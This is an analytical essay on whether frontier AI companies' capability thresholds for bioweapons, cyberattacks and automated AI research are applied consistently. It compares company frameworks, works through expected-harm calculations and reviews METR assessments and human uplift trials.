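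Failing an easy test is much stronger evidence about whether a model is dangerous than passing it. Suppose that 99 per cent of dangerous models would pass a virology quiz, as would 90 per cent of harmless models that know the textbooks but could not guide anyone through real work. Failing the quiz divides the odds that a model is dangerous by ten, since 1 per cent of dangerous models fail and 10 per cent of harmless ones do. Passing multiplies the odds by only 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. Once every model passes, the company can no longer use the quiz as evidence that its models are safe, and the passes are almost no evidence that they are dangerous.

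The ambiguity now also affects Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which covers novel weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5 (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic judged that the model fell short of this threshold but called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Fable 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It did not say how uncertain it was or whether its specialists had disagreed.

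### Acting on what a company cannot rule out

A company can still decide what to do when it cannot tell which side of a threshold its model is on. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In the invented example, this means acting at 52 instead of waiting for 60.

The rule makes sense when the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that failing to protect a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as burdening a safe one with needless safeguards. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when

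20 × p > 1 − p

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A company in this position should act even if it thinks the model is probably safe. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable name for such a policy, but it covers a lot of ground. One committee might use it for a 2 per cent chance and another for a 30 per cent chance, and they would then reach different verdicts from identical evidence. Neither OpenAI's announcement about Astra nor Anthropic's February account attaches a probability to the phrase.

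OpenAI warned that its protections for Astra would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Anthropic said that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It had hoped to show the world evidence of danger when a model reached a threshold, but a warning that a model might be dangerous is much easier to ignore.

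Once a company has treated one model as over the threshold because it could not show otherwise, it will usually have to treat every stronger model the same way. The threshold then no longer separates barely worrying models from plainly dangerous ones.

Anthropic does not apply the rule everywhere. Its automated-research threshold counts as met "if we determine that" one of two conditions holds, so the default is that the threshold has not been crossed. Two assessors can agree about every test result for a borderline model and still give opposite verdicts if one starts from "not crossed until shown" and the other from "crossed unless ruled out". A framework should at least say which presumption applies to each threshold. OpenAI used the cautious presumption in its decision on Astra, and Anthropic used the other one in its decisions about automated research.

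### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal testing. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold.

Part of the evidence was a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is hard to interpret because the model's training data may include material about those flaws, and because the score cannot show how far above the threshold the model is. To address the first problem, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6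 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

This is strong evidence that Astra is very capable. It is weaker evidence that a second group would have given the same verdict. OpenAI's definition requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the announcement describes Astra breaking into a browser and an operating system. OpenAI also summarised the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is looser, because it would allow a person to step in occasionally. A strict reader could have decided that two systems are not many. A lenient one could have called the model Critical in the first week of August. (The definition has an alternative condition, about novel attack strategies, but the evidence OpenAI described mostly concerns the first.)

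OpenAI does not say in the announcement how many experts judged the results, whether any of them dissented, or what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Setting a cut-off for the V8 test beforehand would have helped a little, but no score on 20 flaws in one piece of software could settle what "many systems" means.

The two announcements do not contradict each other, since OpenAI first reported that it was unsure and later that it had become sure. But the same company made both judgments, with more evidence the second time, so they do not show whether two groups would reach the same verdict independently. Tests of Astra by outside organisations are better evidence on that question.

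### Met and not met in the same week

Anthropic issued two verdicts on its threshold for automated research, a day apart, that appear to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, it wrote that it did not consider this model, its newest, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it wrote in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explained that both statements can be true.

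The structure of the threshold is roughly this:

met = replacement OR (doubling observed or expected, AND plausibly due in large part to automation)

Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its research staff. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain.

The other route concerns the pace of progress across several generations of models, including progress that Anthropic only expects. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The verdict in the filing is therefore about where the company is heading, whereas the one in the system card is about a single model.

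A good argument for counting expectations is that much of Anthropic's evidence, according to its filing, comes from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is finished, and the company may have spent months working at a pace its safeguards were not designed for. Anthropic warned in the first version of the prospectus, on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

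But two groups could easily apply the word "expect" and reach different verdicts, because the policy does not say how soon the doubling must arrive or how confident Anthropic must be. On a literal reading, a company that expected in 2023 that automated research would double the pace of progress by 2035 would already have met the threshold. Anthropic presumably means a much nearer date, but it does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. If it had written "within 12 months, with a probability of at least 50 per cent", a second group could have examined the same forecast and said whether it agreed.

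Another problem with the wording is that the threshold describes AI systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, but the doubling measures a company's rate of progress. Some of Anthropic's other commitments, including outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, depend on whether a model has crossed this threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold without naming a model that crosses it, and it is unclear from the definition whether those commitments apply. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". The July wording was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

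### METR as a second panel

METR is the nearest thing to a second panel, because it has judged Anthropic's claims about automated research with access to non-public material. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

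In July, Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 model did not cross the threshold. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded two.

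METR's evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The two groups therefore read the evidence similarly and differed mainly over whether "plausibly crossed" should matter.

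METR then made its own estimates, with evidence up to October. The main estimate uses a composite of many benchmark scores to compare Anthropic's progress after October 2025 with its earlier pace.

| Estimate | Progress as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
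| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall rates that would not have surprised METR | Near 1.3 or near 3 |

A threshold of 2 falls well inside these ranges. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The baseline matters just as much. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. If the company's ordinary pace was a tenth faster than estimated, the 1.9 figure falls to 1.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.7, and if it was a tenth slower, the figure rises to 1.9 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 2.1. The second case changes the verdict even though the models' capabilities are the same.

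People applying the threshold can also disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. If progress had exactly doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old one. That would still meet the threshold as Anthropic worded it, which requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A reader who thought AI had to produce the whole doubling would say the threshold had not been met.

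Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reached a firmer conclusion than her colleagues. After reading the public version alongside Anthropic's policy, she judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the company had already crossed the threshold. She published this on 6 November, when Anthropic still said in its latest filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, on different grounds from hers.

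All these people thought the pace was near double, but they disagreed about what to do with a number so close to the line. Better measurement would only partly have helped. Even if the pace were measured perfectly at 1.97, someone would still have to explain why 1.97 should be treated differently from 2.03, when nobody has shown that anything important changes between them. METR suggested that Anthropic should have written "roughly two" instead of "less than two". That wording would have given readers more information about the risk than either verdict.

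Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because much of the evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic's determination depends on. METR could publish its conclusions, so the public has a second opinion, but it has to take both largely on trust.

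### Stating the score beforehand

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* would make some of these judgments easier to repeat, because it requires companies to justify their cut-offs and disclose when they chose them. Its example of a good answer describes an imaginary company that gives its model a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. The company has registered in advance that it would treat a score below 60 as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. It would treat a score of 60 or more as only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would then test further.

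The example does not rely on one number for two purposes. Its stated weakness is that about 30 per cent of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would probably never use. A reader who disagrees with the reasoning can identify the exact step they dispute.

Several of STREAM's other requirements would produce internal evidence directly. Companies have to report how many times they ran a test and how uncertain the result is. If people graded the answers, the company has to state how well the graders agreed. Companies also have to describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean, and say how much time staff had to interpret them before release.

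STREAM's developers tried a version of this on their own standard. Five people used a near-final draft to score two recent model reports, giving one point for each requirement a report satisfied and half a point for each it partly satisfied. The developers then clarified the standard in response to the scorers' feedback. Before adopting a capability threshold, a company could similarly ask five specialists to apply the draft wording to two existing models. This would take little effort, and it might well have exposed the problem with "expect" and "many".

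STREAM assesses only how fully a company reports its tests, so a high score would not show that the tests were good. Its first version is also limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, although its developers think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks and AI research. STREAM's requirement that companies say what evidence would show their conclusion to be wrong, and whether they registered this in advance, would be especially useful in those areas. For the determination of 10 November, Anthropic would have to name a rate of progress and a date, and accept that its expectation had been mistaken if its models had not reached that rate by then.

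## External evidence: other companies' thresholds and estimates of expected harm

A threshold can be in the wrong place even if every group of experts would apply it in the same way. To check, someone has to compare it with evidence that did not come from the people who set it. A licensing board can look at other boards' passing scores, and an AI company can look at its competitors' thresholds. The company can also start from the amount of harm it is willing to risk and work out how capable a model would have to be to cause that much.

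### How the companies' thresholds line up

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then tried to derive common ones. For Google DeepMind, they used the September 2025 framework, which the company has since revised.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, lower level | None | High | Its only cyber level, for roughly the same harm |
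| Cyberattacks, upper level | None | Critical | None |
| Biology, lower level | Help for people with basic training | High: help for novices | Help for people with low to medium resources |
| Biology, upper level | Novel weapons | Critical: novel threats or full automation | None |
| Speed of AI research | Twice as fast | Critical: five times as fast for several months | "Substantially" faster |

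OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold both concern models that make large attacks on defended targets much easier. But a model could cross one and not the other, because OpenAI describes what a model can do and Google DeepMind describes the harm that would follow. For example, a model that can break into a reasonably well-defended company by itself might be released when defenders are using similar models to find and fix their own flaws first. The model would meet OpenAI's definition, but if the defenders kept up, expected harm might barely change, and it would not meet Google DeepMind's.

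The gaps in the table have already mattered. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and opened a restricted-access programme. That same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 when both were tested on the same simulated company network. Anthropic could still add safeguards, but its policy did not require them because it has no cyber threshold.

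The lower biological thresholds look much more alike, but Anterola and colleagues warned that they agree only in their wording. In the April system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. It added that "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons, on a literal reading of the upper threshold, and that it would probably revise the text. It did so in May, and this problem with the wording explains the revision much better than the changelog does. If Anthropic can't be confident whether its own models have passed the lower threshold, the resemblance to OpenAI's wording is little evidence about where danger begins. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree about a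 given model. Two companies' thresholds would need to meet that standard before anyone could tell whether they were set at the same level.

For AI research the position is reversed, and thresholds that look far apart may be close. Anterola and colleagues assumed that Anthropic's doubling lasts a year and that OpenAI's "several months" means three. The extra progress, measured in months at the normal pace, is then

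Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months

If "several" means six, OpenAI's figure rises to 24. The thresholds also have different triggers, even when the totals are equal. A company that worked at double speed for five years would meet Anthropic's condition early on but never meet OpenAI's.

### Agreement among companies that talk to one another

Agreement among the three companies would be stronger evidence if they worked separately. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which describes its members' arrangements for exchanging information about extreme risks and a growing consensus on which risks belong in a framework. OpenAI has also said that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria. The companies' shared concern about novices making known weapons may therefore come from one original judgment.

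Older industries have the same problem. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have set their acceptable level of risk by copying other industries or countries. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. A reader could mistake this agreement for the result of many separate inquiries. Regulators share no such figure for accidents that kill 1,000 people, and their limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference.

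The companies could produce better evidence fairly easily. Each could give the same threat model to its own panel of specialists, who would choose a level without seeing anyone else's wording. If three panels all set the level at people with an undergraduate degree, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than similar sentences in three frameworks.

Disagreement between thresholds isn't always a sign of error either. A city can rightly demand better eyesight from bus drivers than from car drivers. OpenAI deliberately set its High level for self-improvement early, to leave time for preparation, so there is no reason to expect it to match a threshold at which the danger has already arrived.

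Companies may also measure from different baselines, either fixed or moving. Suppose novices succeed at some task 2 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 6 per cent with today's models and 9 per cent with a new one. The new model adds seven percentage points to the 2021 baseline but only three to today's, so two companies that both tolerate an increase of five points could disagree about whether it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also warned that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will.

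None of this accounts for the absence of a cyber threshold at Anthropic, which the company has not explained.

### Working back from harm

The other check does not depend on what competitors think. It uses expected harm, the average amount of harm per year:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 1 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $50 million of damage:

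1,000 × 0.01 × $50 million = $500 million a year

A company decides that its model may add at most $250 million a year. The total can then rise to $750 million, which means 15 successful attacks instead of ten, so the capability threshold belongs at the point where a model lifts the chance of success to 1.5 per cent. If the company tolerates an extra $1 billion, the total can rise to $1.5 billion and the threshold moves to 3 per cent. As long as the model changes only the chance of success, the rule is

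threshold = current chance + tolerated harm ÷ (attempts × harm per success)

A threshold cannot be calculated without deciding how much harm to tolerate. Somebody who knew the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage exactly could still defend a threshold of 1.5, 3 or 10 per cent. The companies' definitions of severe harm omit probabilities, which is a serious gap because nobody outside a company can do this calculation for its real thresholds without them.

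The formula also shows a weakness in thresholds that describe only how good an attacker becomes. If a model made attacks so cheap that criminals tried 1,500 times a year, damage would reach $750 million with the success rate still at 1 per cent, and a company that tracked only the success rate would miss the increase.

Koessler and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning when they advise companies to start from a risk tolerance. A company then maps the routes by which a model could lead to harm, and uses that map to get from the tolerance to a capability threshold. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way when they decide which safety measures power plants need. Starting from a tolerance helps make thresholds consistent, since a company that chooses its cyber and biology thresholds separately may unknowingly accept a hundred times as much risk in one area as in the other. Fixing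 the tolerance in advance also makes it harder for executives to look at a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

They also thought that companies were mostly asking whether a model could cause a disaster, rather than how likely it was to cause one. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may never obtain the model or defenders may be ready for them.

A company's tolerance has to match the share of the risk it is assessing. American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, which add up to 90 in a million. Later rules replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company that allowed $250 million of extra damage for each of ten kinds of attack would be accepting $2.5 billion in total.

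Koessler and colleagues wanted the calculation to inform capability thresholds, not determine them. A company might reasonably keep a threshold that looks too high given the estimate, because the capability has large benefits or because the company distrusts the estimate. This advice is sensible, but it also lets a company set aside any estimate it finds inconvenient. The company would at least have to publish the estimate and its reason for overruling it.

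### From a success rate to a test score

No company can directly observe whether its model would raise criminals' success rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, so it needs to know which test results correspond to that increase. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to find out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work mainly at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers have often written scenarios and estimated numbers separately, and this method combines them.

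The method has six steps. Analysts choose a set of attack scenarios, break each one into parts that an expert could estimate, and work out the harm that would occur without AI. They then pick a test that resembles each part, ask experts how a model's results on the test would change the estimate, and combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

The link to test scores comes from the question they ask the experts: if a certain task is the hardest that a model can do reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten, how likely is a criminal group with that model to complete this part of the attack? The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They discuss one another's answers and then estimate again. The method closely resembles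 an Angoff panel, with an imaginary AI model in place of the imaginary candidate.

In the invented case, the experts might decide that a model able to do the third task would raise the success rate to 1.5 per cent, and one able to do the fourth would raise it to 3 per cent. The evaluation cut-off is then the third task for a company that tolerates an extra $250 million in expected harm, and the fourth for one that tolerates $1 billion. If a second panel decided that a model able to do the third task would raise the rate to only 1.2 per cent, the more cautious company's cut-off would move up, even though its tolerance had not changed.

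Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers, a security expert, by secretly altering three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent him and inventing reasons for the false figures. He objected to all three. This gives some confidence in the baseline estimates, but the test involved only one person, and past attacks provide some guidance on baseline figures but none on what a future model would add.

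A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of how uncertain that part is. The researchers modeled nine cyberattack scenarios. They asked 43 security experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert made about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different security experts.

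On the ransomware scenario, which both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes 70 per cent lower. Because such differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the invented case, a tenfold difference separates a model that adds $250 million a year, which reaches the threshold, from one that adds $25 million, which falls far short. The human experts also made mistakes, and one gave a figure for a model's effect that was only a third of the baseline without AI.

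In two of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Even accurate estimates for nine scenarios would not give a total to compare with a company's risk tolerance, because the scenarios had to be narrow enough for experts to estimate and so leave out much of what attackers do. The method also probably understates risks in which rare disasters cause most of the damage, which are the risks that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

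### Sixty-eight billion dollars

In 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied this kind of risk model to real thresholds. For cyberattacks, they started from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten kinds of attack and asked what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through the company's servers.

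Phishing for passwords shows how the sums work. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. Anterola and colleagues supposed that AI would add 20 per cent more attempts and that 12 per cent of the new ones would succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Nobody measured the 20 per cent or 12 per cent figures. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing attempts to 12 per cent, the increase would be $35.2 billion.

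The added expected harm across all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year. The reference point for comparison is $1 billion a year, adapted from the figure in California's law, which applies to a single incident. To get below it, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release gives them. Even on the lowest baseline, public access through the company's servers adds $13.6 billion a year, well above the reference point.

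The capability threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed does not follow from these figures. They proposed that stronger safeguards should begin once a model can, at least some of the time, complete an entire attack on a simulated company network. When they set that ability to zero in their calculation, the added harm fell only to $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other simple crimes. This calculation keeps the Mythos-level estimates for those crimes, and a weaker model would presumably add less harm, but about a fiftieth of that sum would be enough to reach $1 billion. If the tolerance is $1 billion, the estimate suggests that their threshold is much too high.

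They acknowledged that the justification for the threshold "does not depend on the dollar calculation". They reasoned that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first completion marks a clear change in what models can do. This change is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it does not show that the risk was acceptable just before the first completion.

The dollar figures are also less reliable than they look. For attacks that take over a company's network, Anterola and colleagues used a success rate of 60 per cent, taken from the simulation. When they multiplied together their estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4 per cent, and they did not resolve the conflict. The lower rate would reduce the contribution of these attacks and of large-scale data theft from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Their calculation also assumes that defenders get no benefit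 from AI. If defenders' use of AI cancelled out all the extra harm from the simple crimes, the lower success rate were right and the baseline were $100 billion, the total added harm would fall to about $0.55 billion, which is below the reference point. That result requires all three assumptions, and the one about defenders is very generous.

### Biology and AI research

Anterola and colleagues could not quantify the expected harm from biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often a complete attempt succeeds or how many people a successful one would kill. Later data can correct a bad estimate for cybercrime, but estimates for biological weapons rest on expert judgment alone.

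Their analysis still helps to show what a threshold should measure. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Help with the hardest stages raises the overall chance of success the most, but most existing tests cover the stages where information is the obstacle, while practical skill and physical materials are the obstacles at the harder ones. Some stages also have more than one way through. An attacker with three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance, gets past that stage with a probability of

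1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

so an estimate that considered only one route would make the attack look almost three times as hard at that point as it is.

The future threshold they envisage would apply when experts' combined estimates showed a sufficient increase in the chance of a complete attack, mostly from help with the hardest stages. Their example of a sufficient increase was a doubling, taken from a signal that Anthropic uses in its own trials. Using that figure would make what should be an outside check depend on a company's judgment. It is also a ratio, and Koessler and colleagues had warned against stating tolerances that way, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, doubling a one-in-a-million chance of a biological attack adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-ten chance, and nobody knows which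 is closer to the actual chance.

Anterola and colleagues did not try to estimate harm from automated AI research, which has no precedent. They looked instead for a rule that all three companies had already implicitly accepted, and settled on progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year:

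43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7

Mythos Preview was therefore well short of the threshold. Anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat this calculation, unlike the companies' own verdicts. But the rule is built from the companies' thresholds, so it can't serve as independent evidence for them. It is also very permissive. When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own threshold, METR's main estimate of its pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, so a threshold of five would have given no warning.

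### False precision

Critics of such estimates can object that $67.9 billion is given to three significant figures although its starting point is uncertain by a factor of ten, and readers may remember the number and forget the range. Koessler and colleagues also worried that a company with a reason to want a low estimate could choose its inputs to get one, and that the result would carry a "veneer of plausibility". A few changes to the assumptions reduce the cyber figures by a factor of more than a hundred, so a company would have a lot of room to do this. On this view, a company that writes "significantly help" is at least honest about how little it knows.

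But a company that uses those words still allows some amount of harm without saying how much. With numbers, people who disagree can identify what they disagree about and look for evidence, which they can't do when arguing over the word "significantly". In the invented case, somebody who thinks a successful attack costs $20 million instead of $50 million would set the threshold at 2.25 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent, and the two sides could look for better data on the cost of attacks.

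Events can also publicly show numerical estimates to be wrong. Murray and colleagues pointed out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, something in the model needs to change. One of their models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out noticeably more attacks once AI masters BountyBench, a test built on real software flaws. Firms that track cybercrime should be able to see whether that happens, although it will be hard to separate the effect of one generation of AI models from other changes. There is no comparable test in biology, so the reply is much weaker there.

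To keep companies from skewing their estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggested that regulators check the figures and that companies bring in outside assessors. They also proposed asking different people about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor decides the total.

The estimates are most useful for catching large errors. Tenfold uncertainty is far too much for choosing between thresholds of 1.5 and 3 per cent, but it matters less when a proposed threshold might allow fifty times the harm its supporters would accept. Kane's drug committees used data similarly, to rule out doses that were plainly too low or too high before debating the rest.

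## External evidence: trials, cyber ranges and incidents

Estimates of expected harm depend on guesses about how much a model would help an attacker. Researchers can replace some of those guesses with evidence by giving people a model and seeing what they can do with it, or by letting the model attack a simulated network. If a threshold is well placed, models above it should enable dangerous acts that models below it do not.

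### The trial behind Anthropic's 2025 safeguards

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) covered seven AI companies and listed only one controlled trial of uplift, by Anthropic. That trial had helped Anthropic decide in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse.

Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

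| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic concluded from its threat analysis that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It does not explain the reasoning behind these figures or say when it chose them. Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It released Sonnet 4 without those safeguards.

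That caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. Anthropic does not explain what its ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent interval for the Opus 4 multiple is about 1.75 to 3.65. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider.

The trial could not have produced the upper figure, a multiple of 5. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. Anthropic also gives an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too, because the largest possible gain was 75. On that reading, the result could have reassured or worried Anthropic, but it could not have put a model above the upper threshold.

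A better plan also does not necessarily have a better chance of success. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, and a plan that scores 63 per cent but contains a fatal error may work no better than one that scores 25 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real attacks and that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

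Anthropic's other biological tests placed the same models differently. On two long virology tasks, it treated scores below 50 per cent as ruling out the dangerous ability and scores above 80 per cent as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one task and 72 per cent on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent, between the two cut-offs both times. On a virology quiz, all the models beat the experts' average, including the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did better than experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the cut-off of 27.

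Every model therefore scored above the threshold on the quiz and below it on the 33 questions. Only the trial and the virology tasks separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, but Anthropic had used those results to decide how to treat the two models, so they are not an independent check on that decision. Outside testers provided better evidence. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some of them found that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

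Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards as a precaution. It also concluded that evaluations of this kind gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Sceptics believe the main obstacles are physical. Researchers would probably have to watch people work in a laboratory to answer these sceptics.

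### Novices in a real laboratory

In February 2026, Anthropic described a long laboratory trial it had supported but did not name. The description fits the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which was published six days earlier. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped pay for the study, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and three other companies helped design and run it.

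The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

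The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore cannot rule out that models cut the success rate to about a quarter, or that they more than doubled it.

Other results hint at a small benefit. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69 per cent against 55), and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

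The trial was too small to answer its question because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had chosen the sample size on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with the models would finish. Because so few did, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from nine percentage points in favour of the internet alone to six in favour of the models. A company that would add safeguards for a five-point rise could not tell from this trial whether to add them. A trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise.

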